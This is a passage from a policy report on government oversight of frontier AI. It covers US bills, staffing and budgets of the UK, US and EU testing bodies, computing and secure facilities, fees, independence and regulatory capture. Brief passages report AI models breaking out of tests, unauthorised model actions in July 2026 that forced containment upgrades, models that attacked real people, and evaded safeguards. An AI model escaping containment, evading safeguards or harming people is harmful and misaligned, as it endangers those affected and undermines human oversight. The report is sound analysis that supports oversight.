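Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary would have to send Congress a copy within three days. A federal court in Washington could review a final order, but courts could not normally block a provisional one, so a developer might lose more than a month of sales because of a mistaken order. Breaching an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful breaches could lead to ten years in prison.

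The bill would also make this procedure the only way for the federal government to limit a developer's model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This provision looks like a response to the letter to Anthropic, but it might not have prevented the letter, because the department cited military intelligence and national security and could argue that those are different grounds. To rule out another such letter, Congress would have to state more clearly that export controls cannot be used to restrict ordinary access.

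The bill also requires a very large developer to respond to its verifier's recommendations but not to carry them out, though later regulations might require that. A developer could reply that it planned to do nothing and publish the verifier's poor opinion without breaking any rule. The Secretary could step in only if the risk was already imminent. The fines of up to $1 million a day apply to duties such as hiring a verifier and filing reports. A plain duty to correct serious deficiencies, with a fine that rises with revenue, would fill most of this gap.

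The bill would probably also end much of what the states do, because it bars them from enforcing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risk. State attorneys general could instead choose to receive the federal reports and sue under the federal law.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed going further, with legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block risky training. A developer with a much stronger new model would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. He does not want a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture".

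Sacks's suspicion is understandable when a leading company asks for rules that it can afford better than its rivals can. But the waiting period would first delay the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic, and reduce their lead. Whether the plan protected large companies would depend mostly on which developers it covered.

The power to block training would address a danger that release rules miss, because a model can break out of a test or speed up further research before any customer uses it. It is also the hardest power to use well, because an official would have to forbid a model that nobody has built yet, based on evidence from earlier models and the developer's plans. METR's reviewers had trouble ruling out a higher risk even when the models already existed and the developer helped with the review.

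A fixed waiting period avoids some of that difficulty because the government would not have to prove that a particular model was dangerous. It would only have to show that the model was much stronger than the last one and that the developer had started using it too soon. The evidence for both is inside the company, so an outside agency could not check either without the resident evaluators that Amodei also proposes.

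## Staff, money and computing power

The evaluators whom Amodei wants to place inside AI companies would need much the same skills as the staff they oversee, who earn far more than governments usually pay. Most other kinds of oversight have the same hiring problem. Testing also takes computing power and secure facilities, so an agency with wide legal powers but a small budget may be able to test only a few models a year.

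### How many people there are

The UK AI Security Institute said in August 2025 that it employed about 250 people, including about 90 technical staff, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Its technical team had just over 30 people in May 2024, according to its website, so the team roughly tripled in 15 months.

The best official figures for the EU come from a June 2026 parliamentary reply by Henna Virkkunen, reported in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The AI Office had more than 140 staff. Over 40 of them, most with technical backgrounds, worked in its AI safety unit, which oversees general-purpose models with systemic risk.

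The US centre is the hardest to measure. Congress allowed NIST to spend up to $10 million on it in the 2024 fiscal year, but there is no reliable current figure for its staff.

| Body | Staff | Technical staff | Funding | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | About 250 (August 2025) | About 90 (August 2025) | £100 million to start with (2023) | Priority use of national AI supercomputers; its share is unclear |
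| US testing centre at NIST | No reliable figure | No reliable figure | Up to $10 million (fiscal year 2024) | No reliable figure |
| AI safety unit of the EU AI Office | Over 40 (June 2026) | Most of the unit | €46.5 million to start with, for the whole AI Office | No reliable figure |

The UK staff count is more than a year old and covers a whole institute, including policy and support staff, while the EU count covers one unit of a larger office. The UK and EU funding figures are starting budgets, so they are a poor guide to what either body spends now.

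Other counts of the EU unit differ slightly. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gave 36 staff in late July. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a New York Times figure of about 40 in September. Staff turnover could easily explain the difference. The choice of units matters more, since including the unit for AI regulation and compliance brings the total to 71 in August, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

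The AI Office has grown, but more slowly than planned. In December 2024, *Getting serious about AI rules*, by the German MEP Voss (2024), put its staff at about 85, with only about 30 assigned to implementing the AI Act. By September 2025 the Office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, which would have brought the total to about 160. In June 2026, however, Virkkunen reported only "more than 140".

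### The extra 38 and the call for 160

On 31 July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that the EU was expanding the AI Office with "an additional 38 people" to monitor AI companies. The number probably comes from the financial statement attached to the Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025, which the Council of the EU published. The statement estimates that the Office's new tasks require 53 full-time staff, of whom 15 would move from other work and 38 would be new hires.

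These 38 people would mainly supervise AI systems, such as chatbots, rather than the underlying models. The Omnibus gave the AI Office responsibility for systems whose provider also developed the model, and for AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. Some would also run an EU "sandbox", where companies try out new systems under a regulator's supervision. The Commission expected this work to help with evaluating models, but the staffing plan was not meant to double the AI safety unit.

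Not all of the new staff had arrived by August, also. Politis reported that the Commission had advertised contract posts in the two enforcement units and expected about 40 to become available during 2027. The financial statement had included six months of pay in 2026, so if these are the same posts, hiring is behind schedule.

Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended a much larger increase, to at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, as Christoph reported in May. According to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), eight think tanks and dozens of experts made the same demand in an open letter. Neither account explains how Pour Demain arrived at 160, so the number is hard to assess without a separate estimate of how many people the job might take.

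### Hiring against industry pay

In 2025 the AI Office advertised salaries of about $55,000 to $120,000, with low taxes. Transformer notes that technical workers at top AI companies could easily earn seven figures. No plausible public salary will match that, so every oversight body depends partly on people willing to earn much less for the sake of the work. The UK institute has attracted such people more successfully than the AI Office, mostly for reasons other than its mission.

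The UK institute can pay more than ordinary civil service rates. In 2025 its advertisements offered senior technical staff up to about £145,000, more than half as a special allowance on top of the normal salary. Many of its technical roles are open to people of nearly all nationalities, and in 2024 it opened a San Francisco office to be closer to the people it wanted to hire. Early recruits included Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, credits a structure that freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy.

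The Commission has few of these freedoms. Its staff must be EU citizens, and it faces political pressure to balance 27 nationalities. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface told Transformer that the pool of European AI talent is very small, and that many in it move to the US or to cities such as London and Paris. Hiring takes months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. At least two people left the AI Office for the UK institute in 2025, although Friederike Grosse-Holz had moved the other way.

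The EU's AI Office spent a long time preparing to oversee the world's most advanced models without the two people who should have led the technical work. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*, reported that the safety unit got its first head in December 2025, about 18 months after the Office was set up. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the post was still empty a year later. The Office eventually appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist.

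Most of the new enforcement staff will be on temporary contracts. Of the 53 posts in the financial statement, 43 are for contract agents, five for experts seconded by national governments and five for permanent officials. The Commission can generally employ contract agents for six years at most. These contracts let it recruit specialists without the long competition for permanent officials, but the specialists take their knowledge with them when they leave.

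The EU could afford more posts. The financial statement allows about €4.9 million in 2027 for the 48 contract and seconded staff, or about €101,000 each. At that rate, 160 people would cost about €16 million a year, less than 0.2% of the maximum fine that Christoph calculated for Alphabet. Paying each of them €300,000 would cost €48 million, which would still be affordable. The harder problem would be political, because the Commission would have to justify paying some engineers more than their directors.

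The US government has special hiring routes, but they have not been quick either. Ordinary federal salaries stop at roughly $200,000. Agencies can borrow people from universities and some non-profit organisations for up to four years. The US Tech Force, a recruitment programme launched in December 2025, had brought in only ten people by late May 2026, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). President Trump's order of June 2026 told officials to hire more cybersecurity staff through the programme.

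### Borrowed expertise

No single body can employ a leading expert in every danger it tests for, so all three use outside experts. The UK institute had outside help with its Zero Energy range and also uses outside testers on a larger scale. According to Beaumont, an exercise with the company Grey Swan found 62,000 vulnerabilities in AI agents across several sectors.

The US centre can borrow the most from other parts of government. In November 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute, it set up a task force with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and ten national laboratories. The laboratories matter most for nuclear risks, because a tester without access to classified information can't tell whether a model's answer about weapon design is right. In 2025 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear stockpile, helped Anthropic build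 a filter for dangerous questions about nuclear weapons.

Even when other agencies have the experts and equipment an oversight body needs, borrowing them can be difficult. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the US government has classified intelligence, weapons experts and secure computers, but lacks usable arrangements for bringing them together to evaluate AI models. Staff need security clearances, and agencies need rules for sharing data. The government also lacks some things that only AI developers have, including the latest methods and the people who know them.

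The EU relies on its Scientific Panel, which has 60 independent experts serving two-year terms. According to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026), the panel advises on systemic risks, model classification, evaluation methods and cross-border market surveillance. The AI Office can also appoint its members to carry out evaluations. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

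The panel adds a lot of knowledge but not much labour, because its members have other jobs. If each gave two days a month, they would provide 1,440 days a year, about the work of six or seven full-time employees. Members can tell the AI Office which tests to run and whether a developer's argument makes sense, but the Office needs its own staff, or contractors, for weeks of testing.

The EU's AI Office has some money for contractors. In July 2025 Wired-Gov's *Dispatch from Brussels* described a €9 million EU project covering safety, security and fundamental rights, which seems to be the office's contract for outside technical help. Christoph warns that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models. Institutes, regulators, developers and any future American verifiers will all compete for the same people.

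### How many evaluators the work might take

A simple model gives a rough idea of the numbers. Its inputs are illustrative and do not describe any real agency. Suppose developers release 20 frontier models a year, and an agency tests each for five kinds of risk, such as hacking and biological weapons. Each kind takes eight people four weeks, about the 20 business days that the EU's code describes as suitable for most tests. The total is

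20 × 5 × 8 × 4 = 3,200 person-weeks

If each person works 44 weeks a year after holidays, illness and training, the agency needs 3,200 / 44, or about 73 full-time evaluators.

The number of staff needed depends heavily on the number of releases and the amount of automation. Automation could help run tasks, grade answers and search transcripts. The automated cases below assume that it cuts the labour for half of the work by 80%, so the whole job takes 60% as many people as it would without automation.

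| Case | Person-weeks | Full-time evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| 20 releases | 3,200 | 73 |
| 40 releases | 6,400 | 145 |
| 20 releases, partly automated | 1,920 | 44 |
| 40 releases, partly automated | 3,840 | 87 |

If releases double, even this much automation leaves the agency needing more people than it started with.

The staffing model also leaves out the work of building tests, which automation may not reduce as much. Suppose the agency builds one major new test a year for each kind of risk, and each takes six people 22 weeks, about as long as Zero Energy took. This adds 660 person-weeks, or 15 people. The agency will need them even if nobody releases an AI model that year, and it will need more if AI models keep beating new tests at the first attempt. It will also need lawyers, managers and security staff.

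Releases are also unevenly spaced. In the staffing model, each test occupies 40 people for four weeks, so testing two releases in the same month takes 80 people and testing three takes 120. OpenAI and Anthropic both released major models in September 2026. An agency with only enough staff for an average month would have to shorten some tests, ask developers to wait or skip a release. The UK institute had four days with GPT-6.2 Astra, which suggests that short tests are already common, although rerunning an existing test takes much less time.

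The AI Office does not have to test every model itself, because developers send it their own results. If checking a developer's evidence for each kind of risk takes three people two weeks, twenty releases would need 600 person-weeks, or about 14 people. Full tests of a quarter of the models would need another 18. The total of 32 is close to the size of the current safety unit, so very few people would be left to investigate incidents, answer companies' lawyers and prepare cases for court.

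On these assumptions, the AI Office has enough staff to read what developers send and examine a few models closely, but not to test every model independently. With 160 people it probably could, even if models were released faster, so Pour Demain's figure is reasonable if that is the aim. In November the think tank and others asked EU leaders for something in between, the capacity to verify developers' claims about computing use and evaluation results. Spot checks would need fewer people than testing every model and would still give developers a reason to report accurately.

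In the US, the size of the testing staff could determine how much a new law achieves. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed that the centre evaluate every frontier model before release. Under the proposal, the centre could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed a deadline. Khan observes that such a requirement would bind companies only as far as the centre had the staff and tools to keep up. If Congress wanted weak oversight, it could pass this law and then not fund the evaluators. Khan also suggests that because there are roughly five frontier developers, a government team could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

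### Computing and secure facilities

The cost of computing depends mainly on how long testers let a model work. Suppose an institute gives a model 1,000 tasks, with ten attempts at each and up to 20 million tokens per attempt. If the model uses its whole allowance, that comes to 200 billion tokens. At an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, the tests cost $1 million. A limit of 200,000 tokens per attempt would reduce the cost to $10,000, but tests with such low limits understate what newer models can do. Testing twenty releases at the higher limit would cost $20 million, twice what Congress allowed the US institute for all its work in 2024.

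Some of the most valuable tests are much cheaper to run. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 attempts at the Zero Energy range cost about $2,000 at the median price. The main expense was the five months of specialists' time needed to build the range. An institute with a generous computing budget and few experienced engineers could therefore run many easy tests thoroughly but would struggle to build harder ones like this.

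Testers need their own hardware for open-weight models, and for any closed model whose weights a developer hands over. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 gigabytes when stored at one byte each. That is slightly more than the 640 gigabytes of memory in a standard server with eight 80-gigabyte AI chips, so testers would need a second server, or a newer one, just to load the model. Running thousands of long tasks at once takes many more servers.

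The UK institute has priority use of the national research supercomputers, including Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has more than 5,000 AI chips. The taskforce that preceded the institute helped to set up Isambard-AI. Other British researchers share these supercomputers, so the machines' total capacity is a poor guide to how much the institute can use during a busy month.

Unreleased models need more protection than ordinary research, because a stolen copy could end up with a criminal group or a foreign government. Secure arrangements take time to set up, as ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, found with Anthropic's model. An overseer should therefore make them before a model arrives.

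Secrecy also limits who can do the testing. A security clearance can take months, and British vetting for the most sensitive posts normally requires years of residence in the country. The UK institute can hire people of almost any nationality, which helps it recruit, but some of them may be unable to work on its most secret tests for a long time. An agency whose work mostly requires secret knowledge will have fewer candidates than one that mostly needs good engineers.

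Test facilities have to contain the models as well as prevent theft. After the unauthorised actions of July 2026, the UK institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and needed about two months to build better controls. A body with only a few dozen evaluators could miss several model releases because of one such pause. Monitoring tests as they run also takes staff.

### National authorities in the EU

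National authorities oversee most high-risk systems under the EU AI Act. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) explains that a market surveillance authority checks systems once they are on sale, and can request documents, evaluate them and impose fines. Separate authorities may cover areas such as banking and law enforcement. An official from one of these authorities might be the first outsider to examine software that ranks job applicants.

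Member states had until 2 August 2025 to choose their authorities, and many were late. The digital rights group epicenter.works described a vicious circle in which slow governments delayed implementation, which strengthened the case for postponing the Act. In comments that the Council of the EU (2026) collected early in 2026, six months after the deadline, Ireland supported considering Germany's suggestion to allow more time to settle national supervisory structures, or to have a pause before the Commission acted against late countries.

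There is no dependable count of the countries that have both named their authorities and given them enough staff. When enforcement began in August 2026, the European Commission said only that its success would depend on governments doing both. Adequate staffing is harder to verify, because a government can name an existing agency in a single law and give it no new money. Bloomberg Law's *EU AI Act Enforcement Hampered By Lack of Funding, Expertise* quotes a warning that the authorities "need some experts, some real experts" to understand what companies tell them.

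Because the high-risk duties for the listed uses were postponed, governments have until December 2027 to prepare. A year is enough to hire some inspectors, but probably not to build specialist teams in 27 countries that are all looking for the same people. Smaller countries might do better to share a testing laboratory and keep their own inspectors for complaints and visits.

The European Commission's figures support pooling some supervision in the AI Office. According to a paper from the Council of the EU, the Commission estimated that member states would together need 117 full-time staff for supervision that the AI Office could do with 53. The Commission was arguing for its own proposal, so its estimate of the saving may be optimistic. But one team could plausibly examine a chatbot sold across Europe with less effort than several national teams.

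AI Founders predicts that enforcement will be selective and driven by complaints while staff numbers are so low. Relying on complaints would work for harms that people notice, but a rejected job applicant rarely knows that software gave her a low score, and almost never knows how it scored everyone else. Authorities that wait for complaints will miss many cases of biased software, so they need at least enough staff to examine some products unprompted.

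### Paying from taxes or from fees

Taxes pay for almost all the AI oversight described here. The planned new posts at the AI Office, for instance, draw mostly on the Digital Europe Programme, an EU technology fund. A tax-funded agency does not have to bill the companies it oversees, but its budget depends on politics and does not rise when developers release more models. US drug and nuclear regulators charge industry for much of their work, and their experience is a useful guide to what fees can do.

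Until 1992, taxpayers funded drug reviews at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and companies complained about delays. Congress then let the FDA charge companies fees, and the agency hired many more reviewers. Congress's audit office found that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. The fee for an application with clinical data is now more than $4 million. Fees cover about two-thirds of what the FDA spends on regulating human drugs.

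In return for the fees, the FDA accepted targets for review times, which it renegotiates with industry every five years. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA officials disputed some of the data. If the effect is real, it gives AI regulators a reason to be careful about accepting deadlines in return for fees. OpenAI's proposal would be riskier than the FDA's arrangement in this respect, because a drug company whose review runs late still has to wait for approval.

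The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has to recover nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates. It charges each operating reactor about $5 million a year and bills applicants a little over $300 for each hour of review. Hourly billing means applicants pay for the work they cause, but every extra question adds to the bill. This is hardest on companies with unfamiliar designs, which raise the most questions. In 2024 Congress ordered a lower rate for applicants with advanced reactors, and it is now less than half the normal rate.

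A charge per test would fall heavily on small AI companies and on developers of unusual models. An annual levy based on turnover would be fairer, and more predictable for the agency. The EU already charges very large online platforms for supervision under the Digital Services Act, up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income. The AI Act has no such charge for developers of general-purpose models. If the EU introduced one, it should use turnover instead of net income, because a developer that spends heavily and makes a loss would otherwise pay nothing.

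The Omnibus proposal included a narrower fee for providers that apply to the Commission for an outside conformity assessment of a high-risk system. New York's RAISE Act puts its new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which already recovers most of its costs from the banks and insurers it supervises. Applying the same method to AI would divide the office's costs among a handful of large developers, so each would bear a noticeable share of any increase.

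Fees can also give companies influence over their overseer, and they work only if companies can't avoid paying. Drug makers pay the FDA because they can't sell their drugs otherwise. The UK institute can't stop a developer from releasing a model, and charging for tests would give developers another reason to decline them. Voluntary testing therefore has to rely mainly on public money. A regulator with legal powers could charge a levy for routine supervision, but it should still get enough tax funding to investigate a developer that is fighting it in court.

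## Independence, secrecy and accountability

Fees are only one way an oversight body can come to depend on people with a stake in its findings. A minister who wants good news about AI can replace its director, a developer can withhold its next model, and an intelligence agency can insist that a report stays secret. A body can be safe from one pressure and exposed to another. The US testing centre, for example, is funded by taxes, but in June 2026 administration officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its reviews of AI models.

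### What protects an overseer

An oversight body's usual protection from ministers is a statute. If a statute sets out the body's tasks, only the legislature can change them. The statute can also give the body's head a fixed term and guarantee the body a budget. Conflict-of-interest rules protect the body from industry by keeping staff off cases that involve a recent employer or a company whose shares they own. Independence from the security services is harder to write into law, because people who test models for knowledge of weapons need classified information. It depends mostly on whether a civilian decides what to publish and whether anyone outside those services can read what stays secret.

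| Protection | UK AI Security Institute | US CAISSI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks set by statute | No | No | Mostly, in the EU AI Act |
| Head with a fixed term in law | No | No | No |
| Budget of its own | No, part of its department's | No, part of NIST's | No, part of the Commission's |
| Conflict rules | General civil service rules | General federal ethics rules | General EU staff rules; members of the Scientific Panel must also be independent of AI providers |
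| Duty to publish test results | No | No | No |
| Ties to security services | The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, helps with some tests | Joint work with the NSA and other agencies | Few |

The AI Office has the strongest legal position, since no single country's ministers can rewrite the AI Act and the EU treaties forbid European commissioners to take instructions from any government. But the Office is a department of the European Commission, which is led by politicians. The Commission decides whether to fine American developers and also negotiates trade with the United States. The Act also requires the Commission to evaluate its own department by August 2028, assessing whether the Office works well and has enough power.

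The UK institute has no comparable legal basis. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said he would turn it into an arm's-length body, but two years later it is still part of the technology department.

### What the renamings changed

The name changes are a useful test of political independence because we can compare what ministers announced with what the staff continued to do.

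| Body and period | Stated tasks |
|---|---|
| US AI Safety Institute, November 2023 to June 2025 | Advance the science of AI safety, write guidance for developers and test models |
| CAISI, June 2025 to autumn 2026 | Be industry's main contact in government; test for "demonstrable risks" such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons; compare American and foreign systems; resist burdensome foreign regulation |
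| CAISSI, since autumn 2026 | The same, with "SI" in place of "AI" |
| UK AI Safety Institute, November 2023 to February 2025 | Test for dangerous abilities, harm to society, weak safeguards and loss of control |
| UK AI Security Institute, since February 2025 | Concentrate on security risks, including weapons, cyberattacks and crime; no focus on bias or freedom of speech |

The latest American renaming left the centre's stated work almost unchanged. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the order of 29 September defines super intelligence as whatever US law already defines as AI. The tasks NIST lists for CAISSI match those in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) nearly word for word.

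In June 2025 the institute's duties changed along with its name. Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained of "censorship and regulations" and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", although the institute's standards had always been voluntary. The renamed centre was also to represent American industry abroad and assess rival countries' models. *Wired* had already reported in March 2025 that NIST's new instructions to the institute's research partners dropped "AI safety" and "AI fairness" and asked them to reduce "ideological bias".

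Testing continued after the US AI Safety Institute was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025), Nextgov expected the centre to pay more attention to commercial AI's potential but to keep evaluating safety and vulnerabilities. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the change "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". He was largely right about the testing. The group of agencies that the old institute had brought together to test for national security risks kept growing under CAISI, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. In *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations*, NIST also credits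 CAISI with founding the international network of institutes in November 2024, seven months before the institute was renamed.

Kyle announced the UK AI Security Institute's new name three days after the Paris AI summit of February 2025, where the American vice-president, JD Vance, had attacked excessive regulation of AI. Kyle said the institute's work would not change, although the same announcement took bias off its agenda and added a team on criminal misuse. Most of the programme continued. The institute describes its evaluations as one effort running since November 2023, and within three months of the renaming it had published a new research agenda and its approach to misuse and loss of control. Some work on society also continued, including a later partnership with Google DeepMind that covers AI's effects on users' emotions and on the economy.

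In both countries, politicians changed the body's remit by announcement, without a vote, so neither remit is protected from political change. But the specialists mostly kept doing the same kind of testing, so the bodies' names are weak evidence about whether politicians interfere with results. Appointments and publication are better evidence, and the two countries have diverged on both.

### Political control of the US centre

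In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to run the US centre. He was reportedly out after four days (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). Accounts differ on whether he also lost his place at the centre. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, says the government fired him, while Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, withdrew an earlier statement that Burns would leave. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

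In June the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the story and adds that the centre was expected to keep testing internally. Some officials also thought the president's new order gave another group the work the centre was already doing.

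Since the pause, NIST has listed work on three Chinese models, guidance on handling incidents during training and testing, and the draft on uplift studies. The Associated Press's statement in November that the centre had "stopped publishing its research" is therefore too strong. But the list includes no new evaluation of an American model, whereas in December 2024 the British and American institutes published a joint pre-release test of OpenAI's o1.

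Some of this difference is reasonable, because anyone can download the Chinese models, while an unreleased American model is a commercial secret and possibly dangerous. But as a result, the public learns about the faults of foreign products from its government and about the faults of American products mainly from the companies that sell them.

In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information. The official reason was poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

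Critics of the move fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please industry. Others think it could bring prominence and money to a unit that gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. British experience gives this second view some support, because the taskforce that became the UK institute reported directly to the prime minister, which helped it hire quickly and get things done. Being close to political leaders does the most damage when political staff can also hold back results. Political staff in the US have reportedly already done so, though nobody has produced evidence that they changed a finding.

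The UK AI Security Institute has no more legal protection than the American centre, but it behaves more independently. It still publishes results on leading American models, and in August 2026 it published a report on its own failures in the July incident. Its independence depends on custom and on ministers who tolerate it, and a new minister could end it without breaking any law.

### Regulatory capture

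Regulatory capture is the drift of an oversight body towards serving the industry it oversees. People make this charge freely, and in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) Daniel Carpenter and David Moss proposed a stricter standard of proof. Under their standard, a critic should say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it towards what the industry wanted, and show that the industry deliberately caused the shift.

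By that standard, there is little evidence that developers have captured the institutes' testing. The UK institute has a strong motive to be lenient, because it needs the goodwill of a few companies and has research agreements with several of them. Yet it has reported ways around the safeguards of every system it tested, and it named the Anthropic and OpenAI models that had attacked real people.

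However, outsiders can judge only what the institutes publish, and confidentiality terms can conceal important information. Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm, notes that the June 2026 order makes the US government's early access to models subject to nondisclosure requirements. Withheld information can change an assessment. METR's reviewers, for example, thought less of Anthropic's monitoring after they saw the examples that the company had left out of its public risk report.

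Staff have moved in both directions between AI companies and the institutes. Several of the UK institute's leaders came from Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute, joined Anthropic in 2025, and Rishi Sunak, who founded the UK institute as prime minister, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft. These moves do not show that anyone favoured a company while in office.

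Research on other agencies suggests that the effect of possible industry jobs on officials depends on the work they do. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But a 2015 study of Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers, by Ed deHaan and colleagues, found that those who left for private practice had generally been tougher in enforcement, perhaps because it showed off their skill. A tester who breaks a model's safeguards also impresses future employers. An official who judges whether a developer's safety case is good enough is more like the patent examiner, because leniency in that job is hard to see and pleases the company.

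The better evidence of industry influence concerns the rules. An early draft of the June order gave the government 90 days with a model before its wider release, and President Trump declined to sign it because he thought it would hold back innovation. The version he signed allows 30 days, which Davis Wright Tremaine calls the only substantive difference. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) cites media reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had left his White House post in March, played a major part in the delay and dropped his opposition once the period was shortened. This evidence meets two parts of Carpenter and Moss's test fairly well, but it is arguable whether the public needed the other 60 days.

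Developers reply that an overseer that has little contact with them will not know enough. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* argues that the science of evaluation depends on sustained collaboration between industry, government and researchers. Microsoft has an obvious interest in this claim, but the evidence supports it. CAISI could not have found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent so quickly without OpenAI's help, and few people outside the leading companies have trained a frontier model.

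Overseers can keep most of that knowledge and still limit the risk. American ethics rules generally keep new officials away from matters involving an employer they left within the past year. An institute could also publish a register of its agreements with developers and refuse any term that lets a company veto publication. Refusing vetoes is realistic, since Anthropic accepted METR's analysis of its risks without one. Clear conflict-of-interest rules would also have helped in the Burns case. The administration was in a public dispute with Anthropic at the time, and without a published rule, outsiders cannot tell whether officials were guarding against a conflict of interest or punishing a company they disliked.

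### The dispute over secret rules

The American arrangements of 2026 keep secret the benchmark for hacking ability, the August framework for testing before release, most of the results, and perhaps the score that brings a model under review.

The case for secrecy is strongest for the tests themselves. If a set of hacking tasks were published, attackers could learn which techniques worry the NSA most, and a developer could train its next model to do well or badly on them. Results can also be sensitive, because foreign spies who read that an unreleased model is unusually good at breaking into power stations would know which company to steal it from. The pause on CAISI's reports followed concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

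In a letter to Cairncross and Kratsios (Budd (2026), in *CAISI Letter*), the Republican senator Ted Budd praised the NSA's expertise and warned that adversaries might steal American technology or corrupt models with malicious data. He nevertheless asked them to let the centre publish "to the extent possible", saying that outside researchers build on its work and that its reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products.

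None of these reasons applies well to the framework. An attacker gains little from knowing who reviews a model, how long the review lasts or how a developer can contest the outcome. Secrecy about these matters mostly protects officials from criticism. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that a classified threshold lets the government widen or narrow its review without telling anyone, and the Brennan Center asks what happens if the 30 days run out before the testers have finished. The companies involved may know these details, but their smaller competitors and the public do not.

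Publishing the framework would do much to satisfy Americans for Responsible Innovation. Meeting Adam Thierer's objection would also require limits on what officials may demand, since he expects a system "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's. Nolan quotes a third critic, Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, who argues that oversight of AI "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned".

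Trahan's remedy would not guarantee openness, because the Commerce Department, a civilian agency, shut down Anthropic's models in June with a private letter. A legal duty to publish rules and reasons would do more for openness than a change of department.

Putting security agencies in charge also affects which dangers the government studies. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation, a research and education charity, supports stronger cyber defence but objects that the June order bases federal AI policy entirely on security and innovation and does not mention civil rights or algorithmic discrimination. An NSA test would not reveal that a model ranks Black job applicants too low, and nobody at the NSA is assigned to check for this.

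The UK institute shows that a tester can work with an intelligence agency and still inform the public. The National Cyber Security Centre helped with the institute's Zero Energy range, and the institute published the results for two American models.

The US already has a partial model for reporting on work that must stay secret. The Director of National Intelligence publishes yearly figures on secret surveillance orders without naming the targets. The government could likewise publish how many AI models it reviewed, how many it delayed and on what general grounds, and let cleared members of Congress read the files. A government that can keep a product worth billions off the market should at least have to disclose how often it does so. This is more urgent given Axios' report that officials have rejected or pulled back several unreleased models.

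### Promoting and policing the same technology

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946, and in 1954 told it both to encourage private nuclear power and to protect the public from its hazards. In 1961 the AEC separated its regulatory staff from the people running its reactor programmes, but both groups still answered to the same five commissioners.

The promotional side often won. In 1965 AEC experts updating an earlier study of reactor accidents estimated about 45,000 deaths in the worst case, compared with 3,400 in the original. The AEC did not release the work until 1973, under threat of a lawsuit. At hearings in 1972 and 1973, it emerged that several of the agency's specialists doubted the emergency cooling systems it had accepted as safe. By then few people trusted its assurances, and even some who favoured nuclear power did not.

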